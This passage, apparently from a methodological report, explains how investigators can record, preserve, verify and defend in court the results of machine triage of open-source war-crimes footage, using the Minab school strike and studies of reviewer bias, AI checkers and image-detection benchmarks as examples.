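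If every other download method fails, Auto Archiver requests a snapshot from the Wayback Machine, which may not include the video. Investigators who don't notice that a video is missing will think their collection is complete. Bellingcat advises users to check that important files have been saved, and to treat every capture as unverified until they have established where and when it was filmed.

Investigators also need to record the version and settings of a tool like this. Bellingcat's guide names OpenTimestamps as the timestamping service, but the documentation for Auto Archiver's *timestamping_enricher* describes several authorities that follow a different standard, RFC 3161. An expert who read only that "Auto Archiver timestamped the file" would not know which kind of proof to look for.

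Content credentials are signed records that a camera or editing program attaches to a file, usually under a standard called C2PA. They can add information about what happened before the capture, such as which device took a photograph and which edits followed. Starling Lab's *Project Dokaz* lists a September 2024 project to design mock trials in which expert witnesses face open-source material with C2PA verification.

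Credentials are most useful when investigators control the whole process, for example when they photograph bomb fragments themselves or prepare an enhanced still for a courtroom. They are less useful for social media, because platforms may strip metadata from uploads and many phones do not produce credentials, so a missing credential is not a sign of forgery. A triage system that ranked items with credentials higher would also favour witnesses with newer phones.

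### What goes into a selection record

A perfect chain of custody for the villager's video would not explain why investigators watched it and not 990,000 others. The closest existing model for that explanation is *Methodology for Online Open Source Investigations into Incidents Taking Place in Ukraine* (2022), which Bellingcat wrote with the Global Legal Action Network (GLAN), a group of lawyers that works with Bellingcat on material for courts. The methodology is for people who search by hand.

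The investigators log every search term, including small variations, and the search engine they used. They explain any search whose purpose is not obvious. The browser plug-in Hunchly records every page they open, and they must consult the lead researcher before removing anything from that record. If a defence lawyer later accuses them of looking only for signs of guilt, they can produce the log.

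But the log can't show what the investigator never saw because of a platform's own ranking. Bellingcat and GLAN describe an investigator whose new research account showed him mainstream news for about a week, until the algorithms adjusted to his interest in local Ukrainian and Russian posts. Investigators who run their own triage system can have it log every item it scored, including those that nobody opened.

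The other guidance covers only parts of such a record. OHCHR and the Human Rights Center tell investigators who monitor sources automatically to record each tool's name and version and what they entered into it. Martin and Simon want archivists to explain how they chose their pages. A selection record for the airstrike search might combine these elements as follows, with invented details. The first part describes the search as a whole:

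| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find footage of aircraft near the village struck on 4 May 2026 |
| Collection | List of 1,000,212 videos, frozen on 19 May; hash of the list starts 7c1e |
| Model | Open-weight image and text model, version 2.1; hash of the model file starts b093 |
| Software and hardware | Search program 4.0.2; one graphics card, 16-bit precision |
| Query | "military aircraft in flight" |
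| Settings | One frame per second; each video gets the score of its highest-scoring frame |
| Threshold | 0.50; lead investigator chose it on 19 May, after a trial on other videos, to suit two reviewers for three weeks |
| Run | 20 May, 09:10 to 21 May, 16:45 UTC |
| Result | 10,000 flagged; 990,000 set aside; 212 would not open |

The second part has a row for every video. Here are three of them:

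| Video | Score | Result | Reviewer and time | Decision and reason |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| 0417733 | 0.62 | Flagged | R3, 22 May, 14:07 | Relevant: jet visible at 0:31 |
| 0880216 | 0.57 | Flagged | R1, 22 May, 15:40 | Dismissed: passenger airliner, airline's name visible |
| 0102954 | 0.31 | Set aside | None | None |

The frozen list matters because archives keep growing and "we searched the archive" can mean several things. The Syrian Archive, for example, lists 3,578,591 videos as preserved, 650,000 as processed and 8,249 as verified, but a reader can't tell from those totals how many videos a particular search covered. The list should also separate the 212 files that would not open, which the system never assessed, from the files that scored low.

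Investigators who timestamp the query and threshold before the run can show that they did not adjust either after seeing the results. If they later have good reason to change the threshold, they should record a second search and keep the record of the first.

A second reviewer can check a dismissal if the record gives a specific reason rather than "not relevant". A specific reason also helps someone who later searches the same footage for something else. Bellingcat and GLAN tell investigators to look for military targets near an attack, because these might explain it. A reviewer looking for aircraft could correctly dismiss a video that shows only armed men at a checkpoint, but the defence may want that video. If the reviewer writes "no aircraft; armed men at checkpoint", someone can find it again.

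### Keeping the items nobody looked at

OHCHR and the Human Rights Center do not expect investigators to record all their search results, because they consider doing so unduly burdensome and of little value as proof. This makes sense for a web search that returns millions of pages the investigator never downloads, but not for machine triage of a fixed collection.

If the investigators delete the 990,000 unflagged videos, nobody can draw an elusion sample from them. The investigators could still report a sample they took earlier, but an opponent who suspected that the reviewer had overlooked relevant videos would have no videos to check. If the investigators keep the videos but lose the scores, an opponent can still draw a sample, but can't work out which videos a threshold of 0.40 would have flagged. If the investigators keep both the videos and the scores, they can identify those videos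 in minutes and send the extra ones to a reviewer.

The scores also help when new evidence turns up. Suppose a witness hands over a video that contradicts a published finding. If its hash is on the frozen list, the investigators already had the video and can look up why nobody watched it. If neither the video nor a recompressed copy is on the list, their collection has a gap, and they need better sources rather than a lower threshold.

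Scores take up very little space. If each row of the selection record takes 100 bytes, a row for every video in the Syrian Archive would take about 360 megabytes. A separate score for every second of the archive's 350,000 hours of footage would take about 5 gigabytes. The footage itself, at an assumed gigabyte an hour, would take 350 terabytes, and three copies would take more than a petabyte.

McBrien reports in *The Archive as Activism* that Mnemonic will probably have to store its material for years, if not decades, which is longer than any grant lasts.

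Tools that score live posts pose a harder problem, because investigators may never have downloaded the low-scoring posts. They can keep each post's web address and score, but the post may be gone before anyone checks it. A reasonable compromise is to capture a random share of the low-scoring posts when the tool scores them. Capturing one in every 200 would give investigators 4,950 posts from a discard pile of 990,000, enough for a useful elusion test.

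Privacy law may require investigators to delete material they would like to keep. Most unflagged videos show people who have nothing to do with the case. OHCHR and the Human Rights Center note that some laws set a minimum period for keeping data and others a maximum. They warn that deleting part of a dataset without a clear policy and a log of who deleted what, when and why can cause serious problems in court.

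Investigators who must delete unflagged videos can reduce the damage by first setting aside a random sample to keep. If the law lets them keep 12,000 of the 990,000 videos, about 1.2%, an outsider can still repeat the elusion test on that sample. For the rest, they could keep only the hash, score and reason for deletion. Their lawyers would need to check that this is allowed, since someone who has a copy of a video can use its hash to show that the investigators once held it. Keeping only the highest-scoring unflagged videos would save as much space, but those videos would be a poor guide to the rest.

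### When the same search gives different results

Even a complete selection record may not let anyone repeat the search. Many investigators use hosted models, which run on a company's servers, and the company can update or withdraw them. An unchanged model may also give different answers to the same question.

Some of this variation is deliberate. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and a setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks a less likely one. At a temperature of zero, it should always pick the most likely token and so always give the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't.

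Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the total. A computer that kept only three digits would add 0.4 to 100 and get 100, then add another 0.4 and still get 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and adding that to 100 would give 101.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes how this affects hosted models, drawing on work by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order in which the server adds numbers. The score a video receives can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

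The differences are usually small, but they can push an item across the threshold. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares 12 runtime configurations and notes that users often can't control the hardware. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. If a triage system scores items by the model's probability of answering "relevant", a threshold of 0.5 is in the middle of the unstable range.

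Longer answers can diverge further, because one different word changes what the model writes next. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. Those tests were not triage searches, so investigators need to measure the variation in their own system, which is easier if the model answers with a label from a fixed set. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) used multiple-choice questions because it is easy to check whether two single-letter answers match.

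The easiest protection is to save every output. An elusion test requires only the saved results and the items, so an outsider can challenge a miss rate years after the company has withdrawn the model. But saved outputs can't show how the model would have scored a new seeded test item, or whether a different prompt would have found more.

To answer those questions, investigators need a model they can still run. They can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained model file, and keep a copy with its hash. They also need to preserve the surrounding software, and even then, identical results may require special settings. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs from 1,000 runs of an open-weight language model, but its method is slower. In one of the lab's speed tests, a job took 42 seconds instead of the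 usual 26, and at that rate a ten-day search would take about 16 days. LLM-42, another project, is designed to reduce the slowdown by enforcing identical results only for requests that need them.

A frozen model is worth having if its recall is close to that of the best hosted model. If its recall is much lower, investigators would lose evidence in exchange for repeatability, since a system with 50% recall can miss the same half of the relevant items every time. They could instead search with the hosted model, save its outputs, and run a frozen model as a second search.

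Repeated runs show which decisions are unstable. If a model flags a relevant video in 60% of runs, a single run has a 40% chance of missing it. If investigators run the model five times and review anything it flags at least once, the chance of missing it falls to 0.4⁵, or about 1%, provided the runs vary independently. But if each run also has a 1% chance of flagging any given irrelevant video, using five runs instead of one raises the number of false flags in a collection of a million videos from about 10,000 to about 49,000.

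Most investigators would do better to repeat the search only for a random sample and for items near the threshold, and to report how many decisions changed. Repeating the search will not reveal a consistent mistake, such as giving dark footage a low score every time.

### When the party under investigation keeps the logs

An AI company usually holds the transcripts of its own agents, and an army holds its own drone footage. If the company hashes its transcripts on the day it hands them over, a later match shows that the investigators didn't change them, but it doesn't show whether the company changed them before the handover. The company could also search its logs ten times with different prompts and report only the search that found the least.

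It is much harder to rewrite logs if the company has to commit to them before anyone knows which ones will matter. At the end of each day, it can combine that day's log with the previous day's hash and hash the result:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *L*ₙ)

Here *L*ₙ is the log for day *n*, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The company sends each day's hash to an outside body. If the company later alters a transcript from March, the hashes for the day of that transcript and every later day will no longer match the deposited ones. The outside body receives only 64 characters a day and learns nothing about the log's contents.

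A hash does not help if the company altered the log before hashing it or never logged the event. Investigators then need records that the company doesn't control, such as the access logs of a website that its agent visited.

The same approach works for searches. The company can deposit the list of transcripts, the query and the threshold before each run, and a hash of the complete scores afterwards. If it numbers its searches, a missing one will be easier to notice. A dishonest company could still run a trial search secretly, so it is better for investigators to receive the whole collection and search it themselves.

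Human rights investigators already use outside custodians. Mnemonic, which GLAN's *Justice & accountability unit* describes as an independent third party, preserves material for Bellingcat's court-focused investigations. The United Nations General Assembly created another custodian in 2016, the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism for Syria. Opinio Juris' *Lessons from and for Syria* (2025) explains that the Mechanism builds cases and preserves evidence without being tied to a particular court.

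A custodian's independence depends on who is searching. Mnemonic can hold Bellingcat's originals independently, but when it searches the Syrian Archive it is both searcher and custodian, so another body should hold the list of videos and the scores. Bellingcat and GLAN ask investigators to send Mnemonic any link that could be relevant, even if they are unsure. That protects the material investigators noticed, but to let someone else check what a machine search missed, a custodian would also need the unflagged items and their scores.

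## Verifying what the machine flagged

Investigators use verification to establish whether an aircraft really struck the village, which they can't learn from records of where a video came from and why somebody watched it, however good those records are. They developed their verification methods before machines began choosing what they looked at, and the methods still work on flagged items. But reviewers who know that a machine picked an item are prone to some additional mistakes.

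### Source, file and content

OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley divide verification into three analyses, whose results investigators then compare.

In source analysis, investigators try to find out who made or posted the item and whether that person had a reason to mislead. They check whether the account's other posts match what it claims, who funds the account, and whether it has ties to a party in the conflict. They also look for the earliest copy, which OHCHR and the Human Rights Center prefer to call the "first copy found online" because someone may have deleted the original or shared it privately beforehand. If the author is anonymous, investigators can often authenticate the item in other ways.

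Technical analysis covers the file itself, including its metadata and any signs of alteration. It may reveal little about social media footage because platforms often strip metadata.

In content analysis, investigators compare what they see and hear in a clip with facts they can check elsewhere, such as the position of a building or the weather on a given day. *Geolocation* means working out where the clip was filmed, and *chronolocation* means working out when. Investigators also ask whether the clip is complete, whether it is internally consistent, and whether other evidence supports it. They need to watch for circular reporting, where several seemingly independent sources all repeat a single source.

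The Protocol contains little guidance on machine-processed material beyond a warning that investigators who use algorithms to analyse data must be aware of the risk of bias.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, during US and Israeli airstrikes on Iran, an explosion destroyed much of a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. Human Rights Watch investigated this attack, mentioned earlier, without machine triage. Several other organisations also explained how they checked the footage.

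New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026) ran screenshots from a video of the damaged school through reverse image searches on Google, Bing and Yandex, and found no copy from before 28 February. An older copy would have shown that the video came from another event, but finding none is weaker evidence, because search engines don't index everything. Checking an image's origin also exposed a false claim. Some accounts blamed a failed IRGC rocket and posted a picture of the supposed launch, but another researcher traced the picture to Zanjan, about 800 miles from Minab. It showed snowcapped mountains, which aren't visible from Minab.

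A source told the reporter which road the school was on. To geolocate the school, the reporter spent about 30 minutes following that road on satellite maps, looking for trees and a building outline that matched the video. New Lines Magazine describes three people as having independently reached the same coordinates, but the reporter also acknowledges seeing someone else's match on Telegram before finishing, which sped up the work. That match may well have been right, but the reporter's result was not a fully independent check on it.

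**Dating.** Human Rights Watch (2026) found the school intact in a satellite image taken at 10:23 am, and the first video of the attack appeared online at 11:47, leaving an 84-minute window for the attack. Shadows helped establish the order of events, because a shadow's direction gives the approximate time when the place and date are known. In Minab in late February, shadows point north-west in the morning and north-east in the afternoon. Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* compares the shadows in several videos with a sun-position calculator. It dates one video of missiles hitting the area to between 10:30 and 11:30, footage of the smouldering school to around the same time, and a video of a missile hitting the IRGC compound to between 13:30 and 14:30.

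That afternoon video, which Iran's Mehr News Agency published on 8 March, showed a weapon most clearly. Amnesty International's *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) concludes from the wings and large squared fins that it was very likely a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that four of five munitions experts who watched the footage thought it was probably a Tomahawk, while the fifth thought it was a glide bomb. The United States was the only party to the conflict with Tomahawks.

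According to Amnesty International, the video does not show a missile hitting the school. *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls' school* (Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero, 2026) reports that Bellingcat's head of research initially thought the school was probably struck in the same attack. The shadows later indicated that the school was hit in a first wave and that the filmed missile arrived in a second. The morning video shows an explosion in the school's immediate area, but Bellingcat could not tell whether the school or a building about 100 metres away was hit.

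The case against the United States therefore depended on other evidence. Human Rights Watch found at least eight impact points across the site, some with small round entry holes in the roofs, which suggests accurate guided weapons and is hard to reconcile with a single stray rocket. Iranian state media showed fragments that they said came from the missile that hit the school. Bellingcat identified them as parts of a Tomahawk but could not verify where they were found. It also cites media reports that a preliminary US military investigation found the US had probably struck the school. That finding is particularly strong corroboration because the US military had no interest in reaching it.

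Neither Amnesty International nor Human Rights Watch could confirm the Iranian authorities' figure of 168 dead, because Iran had shut down the internet and their researchers could not safely interview witnesses or visit the site.

### What changes when a machine chose the item

In the earlier example of an archive of 3 million videos, a good detector produced 990 correct hits and about 3,000 false ones. The false hits show the objects in the archive that look most like the bomb, so a reviewer who confirms a hit because the object looks right is largely repeating the detector's test. The reviewer needs evidence that the detector did not use, such as a serial number, the object's size compared with a nearby brick, or a second view of the object.

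Reviewers may also trust the machine too much, a tendency called *automation bias*. The US public defence workers whom Cheong and colleagues interviewed wanted mandatory human verification of AI output, but a person who usually agrees with the machine adds little protection. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 test scans. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82% and 46% correctly.

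A ranked list can have a similar effect even without a displayed score. In *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012), Dror, Wertheim and colleagues gave 23 fingerprint examiners 3,680 lists of possible matches from a computer search as part of their normal casework. The researchers varied the position of the true match, which affected how often examiners missed it. Examiners also wrongly identified prints more often near the top of a list, even when the true match was further down. Investigators who review videos from the highest score down work in much the same way.

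Selection can mislead reviewers even if they judge every item correctly. Suppose a triage system had searched the Minab footage for cruise missiles. It would have flagged the afternoon video. Reviewers would have seen a Tomahawk and smoke near the school, and might easily have concluded that this missile hit the school. The system would have set aside the footage of the smouldering building because it contains no missile, but the shadows in that footage indicate that the school was hit earlier. Once investigators have a promising flagged item, they need to search again for everything from that place and day, whatever it shows.

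Reviewers can make the opposite mistake and dismiss good flags. People who rarely find what they are looking for become worse at noticing it. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures:

| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Professionals have the same difficulty. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal breast screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same scans in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

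Triage partly protects reviewers from this effect, because it raises the share of relevant items they see. In the running example, relevant videos make up about 0.3% of the archive but 20% of the flagged pile. An elusion test is especially vulnerable, because the reviewer checks a sample of the discard pile, where only one video in a thousand is relevant. Reviewers of flagged videos can face a similar problem if the detector's precision is very low, so when the threshold is lowered to raise recall, they may miss some of the additional relevant videos it flags.

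### Safeguards for reviewers

The simplest protection is to hide the score and shuffle the flagged items. Reviewers write down their own judgment before they see the score, and the record keeps both that judgment and any later change. The mammography and fingerprint experiments support this indirectly, by showing how much a suggestion or a position in a list can sway experts. Mtriage instead displays brighter marks where its model's confidence is higher.

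Hiding all of the machine's output from reviewers would waste time. If an aircraft appears for one second in a ten-minute video, a reviewer needs to know where to look. Investigators could show the flagged moment with several randomly chosen moments from the same video, without indicating which one the machine flagged.

Investigators can also mix in decoys, items whose correct answer they already know. The seeded test items described earlier show how often reviewers dismiss correct flags, and lookalikes, such as videos of a harmless object that resembles the bomb, show how often they accept incorrect ones. If a reviewer accepts 10 of 50 lookalikes, the estimated false acceptance rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 34%. The breast screening study used hidden test scans similarly.

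Decoys can also improve performance. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that people spotted more rare targets after short bursts of searching with many targets and immediate feedback. A brief practice session like this at the start of each shift would take much less time than filling half the review queue with decoys.

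Another safeguard is to have two people judge each important item without seeing each other's answers. For example, if the journalists had consulted only one of the five experts on the Reuters panel, they would have had a one in five chance of hearing that the weapon was a glide bomb. Disagreement shows which items need more work, but not who is right.

Investigators also have to decide how to handle disagreements between the reviewers. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 20% of relevant videos, independently of the other, and a video is kept only if both accept it, the pair will reject 36% of the relevant videos. Sending disagreements to a third person avoids most of these errors. Two blind reviews of all 10,000 flagged videos would double the work, so many teams will want to reserve the second review for items that support a finding and for a random sample of dismissals.

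Finally, a reviewer can write down another explanation for what the item shows and look for evidence that would distinguish it from the first. In *Prime Suspect* (2009), O'Brien gave participants a mock police file. Those who named a suspect early tended to interpret the remaining evidence against that person. Asking them why their suspicion might be wrong reduced the bias, but asking them to name more suspects did not. Listing alternatives may therefore do little to reduce bias unless reviewers also have to argue against their own conclusion.

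In Minab, the main alternative explanation was that an Iranian rocket had misfired. Investigators would expect a misfire to leave one impact or scattered debris, but Human Rights Watch found precise hits on separate buildings across the compound. The alternative was worth writing down because satellite images could contradict it.

### When the second checker is an AI

An outside investigation of OpenAI relied on AI readers. Human review is slow, so investigators may want a second AI model to check what the first one flagged. The second model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

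Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts 10% of irrelevant items, and investigators keep only the items that both accept. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly accept 1% of irrelevant items. If they make exactly the same errors, both will accept 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. For cases in between,

Both wrong = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is each checker's error rate and *r* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Here is what that would mean for the 8,000 irrelevant videos in the flagged pile:

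| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Irrelevant videos that survive |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1% | 80 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 260 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 440 |
| 1 | 10% | 800 |

A vendor who multiplies two checkers' error rates and advertises the result assumes that their errors are uncorrelated. Investigators can test this by giving both checkers the same decoys and counting how many both get wrong.

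Computer security is a useful test of AI checkers because security teams also receive far more alerts than they can investigate. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, 2026) replayed four days of recorded activity on a company network. They gave AI agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a real attack in the recording. For each alert, an agent could search the network's logs before dismissing it or passing it to a person. The researchers tried five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

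The best of the five missed 91 of the 225 attack alerts, a miss rate of 40.4%, and the worst missed 70.2%. Together they caught 199, but all five missed the other 26. Their individual miss rates imply that, if their errors were independent, all five would have missed only about 9 of the same alerts. Part of this overlap may be because some attacks are harder to recognise than others. Whatever the cause, agreement among the five is weaker evidence for an investigator than it appears.

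The agents often treated an empty search as a sign that no attack had happened. One method dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts for which its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% of those for which at least one search found something. A search can come back empty because nothing happened, or because the agent searched for the wrong address or hour.

Asking an agent to review its own work made its decisions less accurate. With one review method, the agent corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones into errors, and with another it corrected 25 but introduced 132 errors. With the first method, the agent made 74 of the 95 changes without any new records, so it had usually just reinterpreted the ones it already had.

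Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, which divides the work among several agents. One investigates and commits to a proposed decision. A second challenges that decision using the evidence, without seeing the first agent's private reasoning. A third acts as judge and dismisses an alert only if there is positive evidence that it is harmless or the search was sufficiently complete. The system keeps every search and argument in a log that agents can add to but not overwrite. AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It passed 18.4% of all alerts to people, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other methods.

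The separate review doesn't explain the drop in misses. In the main test, the judge overruled the investigating agent 31 times, always correctly, and each time to dismiss a false alarm. It never reversed the agent's proposal to dismiss a real attack, and it never asked for a second round of investigation. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the investigating agent alone and the full system each found 50, but the reviewers reduced the false alarms from five to one.

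The lower miss rate must therefore come mostly from how the first agent investigated. The system records an empty search as an unresolved gap rather than a sign of innocence, and AIDA made about twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before passing one on. A war crimes investigation could adopt a similar rule with little extra work. A reviewer could not dismiss a flagged video of an alleged strike just because a search for other reports found nothing. The reviewer would have to identify what the video actually shows, or list the places, dates and languages the search covered.

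However, the 3.1% figure comes from a narrow test. Two types of alert accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and nothing harmless in the sample triggered either type. Someone who knew this could have escalated every alert of those two types, dismissed the rest, and missed only five attack alerts with no false alarms. AIDA also missed four of the five alerts from the two rarest kinds of attack. The researchers had adjusted its instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording. It did well on a second recording, finding 19 of 20 attack alerts, but both recordings came from the same family of datasets.

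Results also depended heavily on the underlying model. In the smaller test, AIDA found 93% of attack alerts with one open-weight model, Qwen3.5 9B, and only 9% with another of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B.

### Generated and edited images

Triage can flag a fake as readily as genuine footage, so investigators also have to consider whether an image is AI-generated. Detection software is available, but it has performed poorly in recent evaluations on the kind of fakes that circulate as evidence.

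*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 systems on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had appeared online, many used to support claims about public events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The best system, Google's general-purpose model Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught 60% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two groups, was 79%. The ten specialised visual detectors averaged 58%, when guessing would give 50%.

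These rates make a detector's result hard to use by itself. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 images in an investigation are fake. The best system would flag 60 of them, along with about 155 genuine photographs, so only 28% of the flagged images would be fake. If investigators already have reason to doubt an image and put the chance that it is fake at 50%, a flag raises that chance to about 97%. A clean result lowers it only to about 29%, which is far too high for a photograph that supports a finding.

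Running several detectors is of limited help because they can fail on the same images. For 37% of the AI images, at least three quarters of the systems gave the wrong answer. Small edits to genuine photographs were especially hard to detect. In one case, someone used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared. Almost everything else in such a picture is real, so checking the location and shadows won't reveal the edit. Investigators might discover it only by finding the original or another picture from the same day.

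Some of the systems also relied on clues outside the picture. For 126 of the AI images, Yu and colleagues tested the systems on both the whole post and a version cropped to the image. GPT-5.6-sol caught 62% of the full posts but only 34% of the cropped images, probably in part because cropping removed captions and watermarks that had helped it. An investigator who saves only the picture may lose those clues. A caption can be false, though, so a detector that reads it is not an independent check on the image.

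The benchmark may overstate or understate how well detectors work. It contains only fakes for which someone found evidence of AI involvement, and detectors may do worse on fakes that nobody has exposed. Newer models may do better than those tested. The benchmark also counts AI enhancement as fakery, although a photograph sharpened with AI may still show a real event. It covers only still images, whereas much war crimes evidence is video.

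Reporters judged the Minab missile video mainly by its content. NPR (2026) noted that generated videos from the conflict typically lacked details of a specific place unless it was a famous landmark, while this one matched known features of the compound, including the sign at the clinic entrance. Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero report that Bellingcat also looked for signs of AI generation and found none. These checks were reasonable in March 2026, but they will become less reliable as generators improve, and they would not rule out an edit to real footage.

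A second camera provides better evidence, because a forger would have to make two scenes agree. Iran's foreign ministry later released a video that shows the same missile impact from another direction. But both videos came through Iranian state bodies or media, and the second contained added labels and a few frames out of order. Commercial satellite images of the damaged buildings are a more independent check, because they came from companies that had no part in making either video.

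## How courts and fact-finders test machine-assisted evidence

Suppose a prosecutor shows the villager's video at a trial. The defence can say that the video is fake or shows a different place. If the prosecutor also relies on the software's result, such as a 97% match for a particular bomb, the defence can say that the software is unreliable. It can also say that the prosecutor's search was one-sided or poor and gave the judges a misleading selection of evidence. Different rules apply to each objection, and answering one doesn't answer the others, since a genuine video can come from a very bad search.

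| What the court has to decide | International Criminal Court (ICC) | US federal courts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the item authentic? | Article 69(4) of the Rome Statute | Rules 901 and 902 of the Federal Rules of Evidence |
| Is the machine's output reliable enough to count as proof? | Article 69(4) | Rule 702 and the *Daubert* factors if an expert relies on it; proposed Rule 707 if no expert testifies |
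| Was the search fair and adequate? | Articles 54(1)(a) and 67(2) | Civil cases: Rules 26 and 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Criminal cases: the duty to disclose favourable evidence under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) |

When software flags an image of a bomb, investigators can usually avoid having to prove that the software is reliable, because a munitions expert can identify the bomb without it. This is harder with a negative finding. If a party tells a court that its software searched a million files and found nothing, it is offering the software's output as proof, because no person has looked at most of the files.

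### Open-source video at the ICC

The ICC has few fixed rules about what evidence its judges may hear. Article 69(4) lets them consider an item's relevance, its probative value (how much it helps to prove something) and any prejudice to a fair trial. Under the court's procedural rules, judges are free to assess all the evidence and can't make corroboration a legal requirement. For the villager's video, relevance depends on whether it shows that village on that day. Its probative value may be low if nobody knows who filmed it, and it could prejudice the trial if the defence had no chance to check it.

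In 2010, the International Criminal Court judges trying the Congolese militia leaders Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo required evidence that a recording was original and unaltered before they would admit it. They also required evidence of its date or place if its relevance depended on them. Several later trial chambers have instead let the parties submit items and assessed their value at the end of the trial, a practice the court's appeals judges approved in 2018. Investigators therefore can't assume that judges believe a video because they accepted it into the record.

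The ICC's best-known cases involving online video did little to test that evidence. In 2017 the court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, over the killing of 33 people in seven incidents, relying heavily on videos from social media. A warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed a crime. Gunmen killed al-Werfalli in 2021 before the court could try him. Ahmad al-Faqi al-Mahdi, whose case included videos and satellite images of destroyed shrines in Timbuktu, pleaded guilty in 2016.

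National courts have heard stronger challenges. In 2017 a Swedish court sentenced Haisam Omar Sakhanh to life in prison for taking part in the filmed execution of seven captured Syrian soldiers. He said he was carrying out a court's sentence, but online material helped show that the soldiers were killed less than two days after their capture, which left hardly any time for a fair trial. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence over the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. The evidence included online photographs and videos of a missile launcher moving through eastern Ukraine, which the court could compare with intercepted calls and phone mast data.

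In these cases the judges could rely on what the footage showed and how it fitted with other evidence. None of the judgments depended on whether a machine had chosen the footage fairly.

### Exonerating evidence in the discard pile

Article 54(1)(a) requires the ICC's prosecutor to investigate incriminating and exonerating circumstances equally. Under Article 67(2), the prosecutor must also give the defence any evidence in the office's possession or control that the prosecutor believes tends to show innocence, reduces guilt, or may affect the credibility of the prosecution's evidence. A separate procedural rule lets the defence inspect items material to preparing its case.

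A filter trained only to find signs of guilt makes these duties hard to fulfil. Suppose an archive holds 100 videos of armed men near villages that the accused allegedly bombed. The defence wants them because the presence of a military target could make a strike lawful. An aircraft detector flags the five that also show a jet and sets aside the other 95. The prosecutor possesses all 100 videos but can't have any belief about the 95 that nobody has watched.

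A prosecutor could argue that Article 67(2) does not cover those 95, because the article refers to what the prosecutor *believes*. But this reading would give the office a reason not to look and is hard to reconcile with the duty to investigate both sides equally. The office can avoid the argument by running separate searches for exonerating material and measuring the recall of each. Each search needs its own measurement because finding 80% of the aircraft is no evidence of having found 80% of the armed men.

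The defence could propose its own queries, such as "armed men at a checkpoint", to run on the same frozen collection. A neutral body would be the best choice to run them, since the queries could reveal the defence's strategy to the prosecutor. Giving the defence the whole archive would not solve the problem, because a small team can't watch a million videos and some of the videos may identify witnesses who are in danger.

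In 2008, ICC judges halted the case against Thomas Lubanga, another Congolese militia leader, because the prosecutor held more than 200 potentially exonerating documents and could not disclose them. Most had come from the United Nations under confidentiality agreements. The trial began in 2009, after the judges were able to examine the documents. Lubanga's prosecutor knew that the documents existed and why they mattered, whereas neither side may know what to ask for among documents that AI triage has discarded.

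### Proving that an item is authentic in the United States

Under Rule 901(a), a party that offers a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. Testimony from the person who filmed it is usually enough. For some items, Rule 902 allows a written certificate instead of a live witness. Since 2017, a qualified person has been able to certify under Rule 902(14) that a copy's hash matches the original's, so an investigator who has kept a good chain of custody may not need to testify in court.

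Rule 902(13) allows a similar certificate for records generated by an electronic process. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that proposes changes to the evidence rules, stresses in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that this rule covers authenticity and does not ensure reliability. A certificate could prove that a triage system gave the villager's video a score of 0.62, but not that the score was reliable.

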